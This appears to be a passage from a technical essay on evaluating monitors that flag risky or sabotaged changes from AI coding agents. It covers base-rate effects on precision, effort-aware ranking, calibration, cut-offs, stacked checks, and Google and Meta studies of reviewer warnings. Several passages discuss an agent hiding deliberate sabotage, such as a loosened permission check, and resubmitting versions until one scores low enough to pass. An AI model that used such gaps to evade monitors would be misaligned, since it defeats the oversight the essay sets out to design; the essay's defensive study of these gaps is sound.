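If AUC is unchanged but the false-positive rate has risen from 2% to 6%, the monitor still ranks the new model's changes as well as before and probably needs only a new cut-off. A lower AUC means the ranking is worse, which a new cut-off can't fix, so the team has to retrain the monitor on the new model's code. They could perhaps start with the old labeled cases that most resemble the new ones, as in Turhan's filter, although old cases won't help with a kind of flaw that the old model never produced.

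Evaluators should also break down the results by type of flaw, because a monitor could get better at catching SQL injection while missing more of the loosened permission checks. The same test works for a probe, though probes also have transfer problems. A model that deliberately hides the flaws in its code is a harder case than any of these.

Collecting the bad cases takes the most effort. Suppose the monitor's true recall is 80% on the old model's flaws and 60% on the new one's. With independent sets of cases, the team would need about 80 bad changes from each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 from each, the team would probably miss the drop.

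A team that can't produce that many should keep collecting cases after the switch. Reviewing only flagged changes won't reveal what the monitor misses, so engineers also need to read some unflagged changes chosen at random. If they read 100 and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the unflagged changes could still be bad, at 95% confidence. At a company that merges 10,000 unflagged changes a month, that could be up to 300 bad changes.

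## How many alarms reviewers can handle

A team can lower its monitor's cut-off to miss fewer problems, but its reviewers then get more alarms and may not have time for them. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that lines per human-submitted change at Meta more than doubled in one year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of coding agents, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

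### Precision when bad changes are rare

Precision depends on the base rate p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Out of N changes, pN are bad, and the monitor flags a fraction r of them, which makes prN correct alarms. The other (1 − p)N changes are good, and the monitor flags a fraction f of them, which makes (1 − p)fN false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels N:

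precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table applies the formula to two examples. The rates for ordinary bugs are close to those of Kamei's predictors. The rates for sabotage are invented, although 1% is a common false-positive rate in tests of probes.

| | Ordinary bugs | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad changes | 1,500 (15%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Recall | 64% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 1% |
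| Correct alarms | 960 | 0.9 on average |
| False alarms | 2,550 | 100 |
| Precision | 27% | 0.9% |

The sabotage monitor has higher recall and a false-positive rate thirty times lower, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 honest changes. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would have to run the monitor on about 33,000 honest changes without a false alarm.

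Even at a precision of 0.9%, an engineer who reads all of the roughly 101 flagged changes has a 90% chance of finding the sabotage, compared with a 1% chance from reading 101 changes at random.

In 2007, defect prediction researchers argued over whether predictors with low precision are useful. Menzies, Greenwald and Frank had reported recall and false-positive rates for their predictors of defects in NASA code, but not precision. Zhang and Zhang calculated the precision, got between 2% and 32% on seven of the eight data sets, and concluded that the predictors were not good enough for practical use. Menzies, Dekhtyar and two colleagues (2007) replied that when defects are rare, a team often has to accept lower precision to get higher recall, and that low-precision detectors are useful in many fields.

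Whether low precision is acceptable depends on how long a review takes and how much harm a miss would do. In the sabotage illustration, the team reviews about 112 changes for each act of sabotage it catches. At 15 minutes per review, that is 28 hours of work, which is well worth it to stop the theft of a customer database but far too much to catch a misspelled button label.

Gray, Bowes and colleagues make a better objection to the 2007 predictors in *Further Thoughts on Precision*. One of the data sets, PC2, describes 5,589 pieces of code, of which 23 are defective. The predictor flagged about 796 pieces, and about 17 of those were defective. Taking the 796 longest pieces would have given the same result, and this was roughly true for two more of the eight data sets. So even a team that could accept a precision of 2% didn't need this predictor, because it could have sorted the code by length.

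### Counting the lines that reviewers read

Recall and precision count a 2,000-line file and a ten-line file as one item each. *Effort-aware evaluation* also takes into account how much code the reviewers have to read. For code changes, it usually works like this:

1. Divide each change's risk score by the number of lines it modifies.
2. Sort the changes by the result, highest first.
3. Read down the list until the lines read make up 20% of all modified lines.
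4. Calculate what share of the defective changes were among those read.

Suppose one change modifies 600 lines and has a risk score of 0.7, while others modify 20 lines each and score 0.2. In the time it takes to read the large change, a reviewer could read thirty of the small ones. If the scores are accurate, six of those thirty would be defective on average, compared with 0.7 for the large change.

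In *Evaluation von Modellen zur Fehlervorhersage*, Mende and Koschke compared selecting 20% of the files with selecting 20% of the code. They sorted the files in 15 data sets by size, largest first. On average, the top 20% of files contained 60% of the defects, not much worse than many published predictors, but they also contained 64% of the code. When the researchers stopped after 20% of the code instead, the largest files contained only 17% of the defects, while a random selection would have contained 20%. The most extreme data set was PC5, where the share of defects found fell from 95% to 6%.

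Many trained predictors also did badly by this standard. Mende and Koschke got clearly better results by training predictors to estimate defects per line, as Kamei's team later did for changes, but the predictors were still far from ideal. In *Defect prediction from static code features* (2010), Menzies, Milton and colleagues found that some widely used learning methods were much worse than simple manual ones at finding the most defects for the least effort. Herbold ranked 26 cross-project methods by cost and found no correlation with a ranking based on measures that ignore cost. A team therefore can't assume that the monitor with the best AUC will save its reviewers the most work.

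### A dispute about simple sorting

If reading small items first helps this much, a team may not need a trained predictor. In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, Yang and colleagues (2016) tested twelve rankings on Kamei's six open-source projects. Each ranking sorted changes by a single measure, smallest value first, and needed no training data. They reported that many of these rankings beat the best trained models. One of the best put changes to short files first. Within the first 20% of the modified lines, it covered 43% of the defective changes, compared with 31% for Kamei's model of defects per line.

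Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, repeated the experiment and got the same numbers. But Yang's team had combined results across projects. Fu and Menzies analyzed each project separately and found that about half of the twelve rankings had lower recall than the best trained model. Without labels, a team couldn't know which rankings those were, so Fu and Menzies used a little labeled data to choose one ranking for each project, a method they call OneWay. Its average recall was 42%, but its precision was only 19%, compared with 46% for a random forest.

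Huang, Xia and Lo (2017), in *Supervised vs unsupervised models*, examined what reviewers would have to do to get the higher recall. Most changes are small and a few are enormous, so a ranking that favors small changes fits many more changes into the same number of lines. The table averages results over the six projects in the expanded study, *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2018), which corrects an error in how the 2017 paper counted early false alarms. In each test, reviewers read 20% of the modified lines.

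| Ranking | Recall | Precision | Share of changes read | False alarms before the first defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short files first | 43% | 16% | 60% | 53 |
| OneWay | 42% | 19% | 52% | 65 |
| Kamei's defects per line | 31% | 20% | 33% | 1 |
| CBS+ | 47% | 28% | 33% | 1 |

With the short-files ranking, reviewers would read an average of 516 changes per test instead of 223, and the first 53 or so would be false alarms. Few developers would keep reading through that many. The ranking is also worse than chance when effort is counted in changes, because a random 60% of changes would include about 60% of the defective ones. It has an advantage only if a reviewer's effort depends solely on the number of lines.

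CBS+, the Huang team's own method, first uses logistic regression to separate changes into probably defective and probably clean. Reviewers then read the probably defective changes in order of risk per line, and read the others only if they have lines left in their budget. This still favors small changes, but keeps harmless one-line edits from filling the top of the list.

Kamei's model looks better than the short-files ranking only when the comparison includes false alarms and the number of changes. CBS+, the best trained model, did better with or without those measures, since it also found slightly more of the defective changes within the same number of lines. Ni, Xia and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about predictors trained on other projects in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised methods for effort-aware cross-project defect prediction*, once they considered limited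 testing resources and the effect on developers.

How to measure review effort is still an open question. Huang and colleagues asked 54 developers to compare reviewing 30 changes with reviewing 10, where each set modified 300 lines in total. Thirty-seven expected the 30 changes to take substantially longer, for example because they would have to open more files and switch between tasks. Eleven expected the 10 larger changes to take longer because each would be harder to understand. *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (2025) shows that a predictor's effort-aware score changes when the evaluator measures effort by something other than lines.

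A team can estimate its own review time. If a reviewer needs five minutes to get oriented in each change and then reads 20 lines a minute, the 30 small changes take 165 minutes and the 10 larger ones take 65. The five minutes and the reading speed are invented, but the team could replace them with times from its own review records.

Bludau and Pretschner argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that effort-aware tests also ignore time and therefore overstate how well predictors would do in practice. The tests by Huang's team, for example, rank two months of changes at once. Reviewers of a coding agent's work have to decide about each change as it arrives, before they can compare it with later ones, so the monitor needs a cut-off as well as a ranking.

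### Whether a score is a probability

Choosing a cut-off of 0.5 to represent an even chance of a defect makes sense only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of changes scored 0.8 turn out to be defective, about 30% of those scored 0.3, and so on.

To check this, researchers sort the changes into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its actual share of defective changes. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of changes in each bin. Suppose 900 changes have scores of about 0.1 and 90 of them are defective, while 100 changes have scores of about 0.7 and 40 are defective. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, so the expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. This error is very low, even though the scores are much too high for the changes that reviewers would see. A team should also check the gap among flagged changes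 alone.

Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, measured the error for three predictors on changes from OpenStack and Qt:

| Predictor | OpenStack | Qt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT | 35% | 33% |
| CodeBERT4JIT (a code language model) | 12% | 8% |
| Logistic regression on lines added | 9% | 3% |

The simplest model had the smallest calibration error, but a well-calibrated model can still fail to distinguish defective changes from clean ones. Only 8% of the Qt changes were defective, so a model that gave every change a score of 0.08 would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which changes to review.

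Teams can adjust the scores after training. *Platt scaling* replaces the score with 1 / (1 + e^(−(αq + β))), where q is the model's raw output and α and β are chosen to fit a separate set of labeled changes. *Temperature scaling* only divides q by a constant. Shahini and colleagues found that Platt scaling greatly reduced the error of the two neural models but barely changed that of the logistic regression, while the results of temperature scaling varied. Neither method normally reorders the changes, so they don't help a team that reads from the highest score down. They can affect the order if the team divides each score by the number of lines in the change.

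Training on equal numbers of good and bad changes inflated the scores of Kamei's predictor, and it would inflate a sabotage monitor's scores far more. If the monitor is perfectly calibrated on such a mixture, a score of 0.99 means the odds that a change is sabotage are 99 to 1. If only one change in 10,000 is sabotage in real use, those odds become 99 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 100. There are too few confirmed cases of sabotage to correct the scores by Platt scaling, and nobody knows the true base rate. A team is better off using the scores to rank changes and setting the cut-off by how many it has time to review.

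### From reviewers' hours to a cut-off

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, and its engineers have 200 hours a month for monitoring reviews. At 15 minutes each, they can review 800 changes. If they use 100 of those reviews for randomly chosen unflagged changes, 700 are left for alarms, so the monitor can flag 7% of changes. The team sets the cut-off at the score that 7% of last month's changes exceeded.

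This step needs no labels, as Huang and colleagues point out for their own method, because the team can count alarms without knowing which ones are real. The team does need labels for the next step, measuring recall at that cut-off on known bad changes. If the monitor catches 50% of them and the company wants 90%, the company needs more review time or a better monitor, because lowering the cut-off will only add alarms that nobody has time to read.

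Meta sets its cut-offs in a similar way. Its risk model scores each change by the chance of a serious production failure, and its developers aim for the highest recall at a fixed share of flagged changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause such failures. *DRS-OSS* (2025) describes a freely available tool and reports that the 30% of changes it scored as riskiest in its test set included 86.4% of the changes that were actually risky. These figures don't show which model is better, because a model that catches 60% by flagging 10% of changes could easily catch 86% by flagging 30%.

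The right cut-off also depends on what happens to a flagged change. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes how Meta uses risk scores during code freezes, when it restricts changes to avoid failures. Changes that score above a team's chosen threshold can't go in until the freeze ends or the author makes them less risky. Meta requires much lower scores for automated approval, by default the lowest 5% for human-written changes. For changes from its AI refactoring tool, the limit is the lowest 20%, or 50% for types of task with a good safety record.

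The changes that went through this approval system caused serious failures at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. But the system picks low-risk changes, which should cause fewer failures whoever reviews them. Meta would have to assign similar changes at random to automated or human review to find out whether automated review is as good.

A percentage-based cut-off can also hide a sudden decline in the coding agent's work, because the monitor still flags 7% of changes and the number of alarms looks normal to reviewers. The team should therefore also track how many changes score above last month's cut-off. If that number jumps from 700 to 2,000, either the agent's work or the monitor's scoring has changed, and the team needs to find out which.

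### A cheap score and a costlier check

A team can put an automated check between the monitor and the reviewers. The team then uses the monitor to select which changes get this more intensive check, much as Menzies recommends for defect predictors. For example, the monitor might quickly score every change for risk and flag some of them. A large language model would then read each flagged change along with the surrounding code, and reviewers would see only the changes that both had flagged.

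Suppose again that one of 10,000 changes is sabotaged. The risk score flags 5% of the good changes, the model review flags 4% of them, and each has a 90% chance of flagging the sabotaged one. All these numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Model reviews | False alarms for people | Chance that people see the sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 0 | 500 | 90% |
| Model review alone | 10,000 | 400 | 90% |
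| Both, with unrelated errors | 501 | 20 | 81% |
| Both, with many shared false alarms | 501 | 200 | 81% |

If the errors are unrelated, the model review wrongly flags 4% of the 500 good changes it receives, so people get 20 false alarms instead of 400 or 500. At two dollars per model review, the company spends about $1,000 instead of $20,000. However, the chance that the sabotage reaches a person falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The team can raise this chance by lowering the cut-off for the risk score, and the extra alarms go to model review first, not straight to people. If the score then flags 10% of good changes and has a 97% chance of flagging the sabotage, people get 40 false alarms and the sabotage has an 87% chance of reaching them.

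But the two checks' errors will probably be related, since both may react to any edit of permission code, harmless or not. In the last row of the table, the model review wrongly flags 40% of the good changes that the risk score sends it, although it flags only 4% of good changes overall. People then get 200 false alarms, ten times as many as the team would have expected from multiplying the two rates. The team should therefore measure the second check's false-positive rate on good changes that the first has already flagged.

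Shared misses matter more when either check can send a change to a person. Meta's approval system works this way, letting some AI-written changes go in without human review only if they pass every check. One check is a language model that must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 and find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests. A bad change gets through only if all the checks miss it. The two invented checks would let through 1% of bad changes if their misses were unrelated, and 10% if they missed the same changes. People would also have to read about 880 false alarms, since either check could raise one.

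Two language models that read the same code and the same description of it may well miss the same things. Running the code against tests the agent hasn't seen would give the team different evidence, even if the tests alone caught fewer bad changes than another model would.

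## What happened when developers were given the warnings

Flagging a change makes it safer only if someone acts on the warning. Most defect prediction research ends once the predictor has produced a score, so there is little evidence on how developers respond. The most detailed accounts come from Google and Meta. Google added a predictor's warnings to its code review tool and later withdrew them. Meta now uses one predictor for about twenty purposes.

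### Google's warnings about risky files

*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) describes the Google trial. The researchers first showed volunteer developers which files different algorithms rated as risky. Peters (2013), in a review with the same title, lists three algorithms. Two were versions of FixCache, which keeps a running list of files likely to contain bugs. One favored newer files and the other favored older ones. The third algorithm ranked files by how many bugs developers had fixed in them.

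Google chose the count of past fixes, which was fast to compute and easy to explain. A developer might disagree that a file was risky, but nobody could dispute the count. Teams said the list looked great, except that it included files they had already sorted out. Google therefore gave older fixes less weight:

score = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(12 − 12tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the date of a file's i-th bug fix, scaled so that 0 is the start of the codebase and 1 is today. In a ten-year-old codebase, a fix made today adds 0.5 to the score, one from a year ago adds 0.23, and one from five years ago adds only 0.002. Google flagged the 10% of files with the highest scores. Reviewers who opened a change to one of these files saw a warning on it. Google hoped they would then spend more time on the change or hand it to someone more experienced.

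Lewis's team compared developers' behavior before and after the warnings appeared and found no identifiable change. A before-and-after comparison can miss a small effect if something else changes at the same time, but Google turned the tool off because it saw too little benefit.

The main problem seems to have been that developers couldn't act on the warnings, rather than that the warnings were inaccurate. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes the person who wrote Google's original announcement, who says that developers judged the underlying ranking to be good at finding bad code. But whether or not they already knew a file was troublesome, the warning gave them nothing to do. The same person compares it to a compiler that reports that new code is probably buggy without saying where. Fixing a bug made the file's score worse, adding 0.5, because the repair counted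 as one more bug fix. Google also worried that these warnings would drown out the ones developers could act on, such as those from FindBugs.

Lewis's team had concluded from conversations with developers that a useful predictor should suggest an action, make its reasons obvious, and favor files that are causing problems now. The weighted count met the last two requirements, so the team blamed its failure on not suggesting an action. That explanation is reasonable, but the trial couldn't confirm it because it didn't include a version that suggested one.

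A few teams already had to decide what to restructure, and they found the reports on their own files useful for that.

### Willingness to adopt and actual use

Menzies cites a 2018 survey by Wan and colleagues in which over 90% of 395 practitioners from 33 countries were willing to adopt defect prediction. But their answers didn't commit them to using it, and the teams at Google also liked the list when they first saw it.

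Destefanis and colleagues say that defect prediction is little used in practice and suggest that doubts about the quality of the research are part of the reason. Better experiments might help, but they wouldn't have changed the outcome at Google, where developers could check the predictions against code they knew well and still didn't find them useful.

The favorable cases that Menzies cites differ from Google's in how people used the predictions. The telecommunications firm used them to direct inspections, and Samsung used them to spend less on running tests. Both companies already had to decide what to inspect or test, so the predictions changed the work without anyone having to convince each reviewer. The person who wrote Google's announcement likewise thought that automated uses, such as choosing which tests to run first, were the most promising. Defects after release fell by 44% at the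 telecommunications firm, but a smaller release or more testing could also have reduced them.

Menzies also cites a study that compared defect predictors with three static analysis tools, including FindBugs, and found no significant difference in cost-effectiveness. Google nevertheless considered the FindBugs warnings useful and dropped the predictor. A FindBugs warning points to a line and names the suspicious pattern, so a developer knows what to check.

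Google's later AutoCommenter works in a similar way. DX's *Using AI to encourage best practices in the code review process* explains that it attaches each comment to a specific line, with a short summary and a link to the rule that the code breaks. Reviewers can rate the comment or press a "Please fix" button if the author must fix the problem before merging. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024) puts the number of changes in review at Google at tens of thousands a day, so even a small share of useless comments would waste a lot of time. Developers also ignore many static analysis warnings, so pointing to a line doesn't guarantee a response.

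### Scores that control a decision at Meta

Meta's risk score began with code freezes. Release engineers originally decided which changes to allow during a freeze, until the company grew too large for that. Experts then listed parts of the codebase to lock, but this also blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a sensitive file. Meta replaced the lists with the risk score.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* compares a logistic regression with several language models at three levels of strictness. The best language model was trained first on Meta's past code changes, then on examples labeled by whether they had caused a severe failure. The last column applies that model's reported improvement to the regression's results.

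| Period | Changes blocked | Severe failures caught by the regression | Severe failures caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| Medium impact on users | 10% | 28% | 42% |
| High impact on users | 50% | 85% | 89% |

These figures come from running the models on past changes, so they are estimates of what Meta would have caught, not counts of failures it prevented. Without the labeled examples, the same language model caught fewer failures than the regression at every level.

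A developer whose change scores too high sees the score, the reasons for it and some ways to lower it. If the change can't wait, they can ask a manager for an exception. Meta had chosen about a dozen measures for the regression from nearly 100 candidates, partly because developers could understand and act on them. The language model learns its own measures, which makes it more accurate but makes its scores harder to explain, because people can't read those measures in the same way. Meta's current version highlights risky pieces of code instead.

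Meta (2025) reports that during a major partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". This is good evidence that developers got more done. The evidence on safety is weaker, because Meta doesn't compare the number of failures with the number in a similar period under a full freeze.

Developers also had more reason to welcome the score than Google's warning, which could only slow them down. During a freeze, a low score let them merge changes that would otherwise have been blocked.

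Meta has since used the score to decide whether anyone reviews a change at all, in the automated approval system that Adams and colleagues describe. For AI-written changes, the system also checks the record of each type of task. If changes of one type have caused a serious failure in the past 60 days, new changes of that type go back to human review. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging, so that a person can still stop them.

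### A randomized trial of warnings

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week experiment at Meta. The researchers took the 5% of changes with the highest risk scores, 15,794 in all, and randomly assigned about half to a new procedure. The system added a named reviewer to each change in that half. Developers who tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer had to give a reason in a pop-up warning before going ahead. They could also clear the warning by adding a plan for safely switching the change off.

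| Outcome | Relative difference from the usual procedure |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13% |
| Changes whose final version was no longer high-risk | +10% |
| Comments | +6% |
| Number of people commenting | +6% |
| Versions of each change | +5% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +1% |
| Time from submission to merging | +0.5% |

Paraspatki's team assigned changes at random, so the procedure very likely caused these differences, but they are small. For example, if 20% of changes would have dropped below the high-risk threshold under the usual procedure, a 10% relative increase would raise that to 22%.

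None of these outcomes is a count of defects. More people commented partly because the procedure added a person. A lower final score could mean safer code, but authors could see the score and had a reason to lower it, perhaps by splitting a change into smaller parts that each looked harmless. The increase in abandoned changes is more convincing because authors lose work when they abandon a change, though some of those changes may have been good.

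Engineers complained that the added reviewer often wasn't the right person. Paraspatki's team therefore trained a new recommender to favor people who knew the files and had worked with the author, and compared it with the old one on another 5,372 changes. With the new recommender, the recommended reviewers left 10% more comments and accepted 8% more changes, and reviewers spent 11% more time looking at changes. But the share of changes whose final score was below the high-risk threshold didn't differ significantly.

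### What made the difference?

Four factors may explain these results: when the warning arrived, and whether it came with a clear action, an explanation and a named person. The table compares the cases on each factor.

| | Google's file warnings | Meta's code freezes | Meta's added reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | During review | Before merging | During review and before merging |
| Action | None suggested | Lower the risk, wait, or ask for an exception | Get approval or add a plan for switching the change off |
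| Explanation | Number of recent bug fixes | Reasons listed | Risky code highlighted |
| Named person | None | A manager, for exceptions | A recommended reviewer |
| Result | No identifiable change in behavior | More changes merged | More discussion and more changes abandoned |

Good timing can't be enough on its own, because Google's warning appeared while the reviewer had the change open. But the warning was about the file's history, so the reviewer still had to work out whether the change itself was a problem. For this reason, Kamei and colleagues argue for scoring changes instead of files. Developers given a list of risky files must still search them for the part that needs checking, but they can check a risky change while it is fresh in their minds.

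Explaining the warnings wasn't enough either. Google gave developers a very simple explanation, the number of earlier bugs in the same file, and they still did nothing with it. Reviewers need to know why this change might fail, and they can't learn that from a count of earlier bugs.

The evidence for a *clear action* is better. Developers at Google asked for one and didn't get it, while both of Meta's procedures offered several. The evidence for a *named person* is similar, but it also includes a more direct test. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that review time fell by 11% when Meta made one person responsible for reviewing a change. This shows that assigning responsibility speeds up review, but not that the person reads the change more carefully.

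Meta's trial can't separate the effect of the named reviewer from that of the dialog, because every code change under the new procedure got both. The dialog may have mattered most, because it made authors at Meta write down a reason for ignoring a warning, whereas developers at Google could ignore one by doing nothing. A company could test this by randomly assigning each flagged change to get a warning alone, a warning and a reviewer, a warning and a dialog, or all three. Without such a trial, the comparison between Google and Meta is only suggestive, because the companies also used very different predictors more than ten years apart.

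### How carefully people review AI-written code

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes if they were still unsure about something. They also wanted to know who was responsible for the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said AI-written changes had increased the pressure from the volume of reviews. Like the survey on defect prediction, both surveys are limited to what people say they do.

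*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to study a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer. The company met the goal in ten months. By then it attributed about 90% of its changes to AI, up from almost none, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. The added changes were also larger. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and when people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

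The company didn't revert changes or fix them after merging any more often than before. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost attention, or many of the old comments hadn't prevented defects. But the share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. Because defects often take months to surface, many from the end of that period may not have appeared yet.

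*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents over seven months of 2025. These reviewers approved the changes in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

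Yu's team thinks the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after approving many changes without trouble. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Another explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and better code should get more approvals and fewer comments. Yu's team points out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That pattern would appear under either explanation, because reviewers usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. The team also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers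 gain experience over time. The study shows that reviewers' behavior changed, but it can't show whether they missed more defects.

Comments have also become rarer on changes without traceable AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures human comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Some of those other changes are probably AI-written too, since many agents leave no signature, so it is unclear how far the rate fell for human-written code. If it fell nearly as much, trust in AI may explain little of the decline. Longer changes would also lower the rate, even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each change.

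Automated reviewers can add to the work they are meant to reduce. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers had about 14% more comments to go through per change and 10% more changes to handle, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by its Codex agent. If a person has to check each comment, the tool saves time only when enough of the comments are useful.

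### From a monitor's alarm to a decision

A code monitor that only puts a risk score on a change would repeat Google's experiment with busier reviewers and probably far fewer real problems per alarm. Suppose the monitor flags the agent's edit to the permission check in the customer database. A risk score of 0.93 alone would leave the reviewer to search the whole change. A more useful alarm would mark the edited line and include a note that users without an account could now read customer records. The monitor would then hold the change until the reviewer restored the check or stated why the new access is needed.

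The company also has to decide who responds to alarms. Someone who knows the permission code would be better than the engineer who gave the agent its task, who may never have read the agent's code and may want the feature finished. Meta's engineers complained when the system picked reviewers who lacked context. If alarms go to a shared channel, everyone can assume someone else is dealing with them.

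Meta lets authors rework a change until its score falls. This is riskier when the author is an agent, which could produce twenty versions in a few minutes and submit the first one that passes. That version may be safer, or its low score may be a mistake. The team should keep the first version's score and, if it was high, send the change to a person even if later versions score lower.

The team also needs to measure how often reviewers stop the bad changes that the monitor flags. To do this, it can plant known bad changes among the flagged ones, with a separate block to keep them from being merged. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of bad changes and reviewers stop 60% of those. Together they stop 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Raising the monitor's recall to 95% would increase this to only 57%, while getting reviewers to stop 80% of the flagged bad changes would increase it to 72%.

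Planted changes would also help answer the question that Yu's team couldn't. If reviewers approve more of the agent's ordinary changes over time but stop the same share of equally difficult planted ones, the agent's code has probably improved. If they approve more of the planted changes, they are checking less carefully, and their team should give each reviewer fewer alarms or rotate the work before spending more on the monitor.

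## Monitors that read the code and the agent's actions

An output-based monitor uses only the agent's code, its actions and, where available, its written reasoning. The table compares three designs on one test case, the agent's edit to the permission check in the customer database.

| | Static analyzer | Statistical classifier | Language-model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The code | Measures of the change, such as lines added | The change or a log of the agent's actions, often with the rest of the codebase |
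| Processing | Searches the code for patterns that people have written down as rules | Combines the measures using weights fitted to past changes | Follows written instructions to judge the change |
| Output | A warning on a line, with the name of the rule | A risk score | A verdict or score, with an explanation |
| The loosened permission check | A warning, if someone has written a rule that covers it | Probably a low score, because the edit is small | Perhaps a comment about who can now read customer records |

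### Rules and statistics

A static analyzer examines a program without running it. To detect SQL injection, for example, it checks whether a visitor's input can reach a database command without first passing through code that makes it safe. The analyzer needs no labeled examples, and it normally gives the same result each time it is run on the same code.

The number of warnings a code analyzer gives depends heavily on which rules a team turns on. For *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, researchers at Sonar, which sells the analyzer SonarQube, applied about 550 of its rules to solutions that five models wrote for 4,442 Java tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's solutions drew 7,225 warnings, or 1.6 per task. About 92% were for "code smells", such as unused code, which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. A team that checked only suspected bugs and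 security weaknesses would have had 564 warnings, about one for every eight tasks.

These warning counts are a poor way to compare coding models, because the ranking depends on whether warnings are counted per task or per line. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most warnings per completed task but the fewest per line, while OpenCoder-8B had the fewest per task and the most per line, because Claude wrote three times as much code. The study's finding that a model's test results don't predict its flaws is also weaker than it sounds, because its figures for warnings per passing task seem to include warnings on failed solutions. The figures match a model's total warnings divided by the estimated number of tasks it passed.

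Standard rules can't cover what a particular company wants its code to do. The company with the customer database could write its own rule requiring any function that returns customer records to call the permission check first. The analyzer would then catch an agent that deleted the call, but not one that loosened the condition inside the check.

*Comparing static bug finders and statistical prediction* (Rahman, Khatri and colleagues, 2014), the comparison that Menzies cites, found static analyzers and defect predictors about equally cost-effective. The two may still find different defects, because an analyzer's rules find patterns somebody foresaw, while a predictor tends to flag large changes or often-repaired files, whatever is wrong with them. A team may therefore gain by using both. *WarningsGuru* describes a tool that does this, using a statistical model to reduce the number of static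 warnings while still pointing developers to a specific line. The 2014 comparison predates coding agents, so the two methods may not be equally useful on AI-written code.

### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can comment on problems that nobody has written a rule for. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, was an early model for criticizing code. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), it influenced the company's later reviewers but was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

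Most early reviewers received only the added and deleted lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it leaves out whatever depends on the changed code. The edited lines would show that the agent loosened the permission check, but not which pages of the customer database rely on it.

OpenAI's newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, so it can check a suspected problem before commenting on it. Trębacz's team found that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and that training it for code review improved the results further.

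The team deliberately gave up some recall to get higher precision, because developers stop using a noisy tool. It wants the reviewer to make a comment only when this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and the trust lost from a false alarm is as bad as losing another 30 minutes. If the bug would take three hours to fix later, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above 45/210, or 21%. A style correction that saves ten minutes isn't worth a comment even if it is certain to be right. But for a data leak that would take 1,000 hours to deal with, a chance of 1 in 1,300 is enough. A company that wants one reviewer to catch both ordinary bugs and sabotage should therefore not require the same confidence for both.

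By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures measure precision only roughly, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

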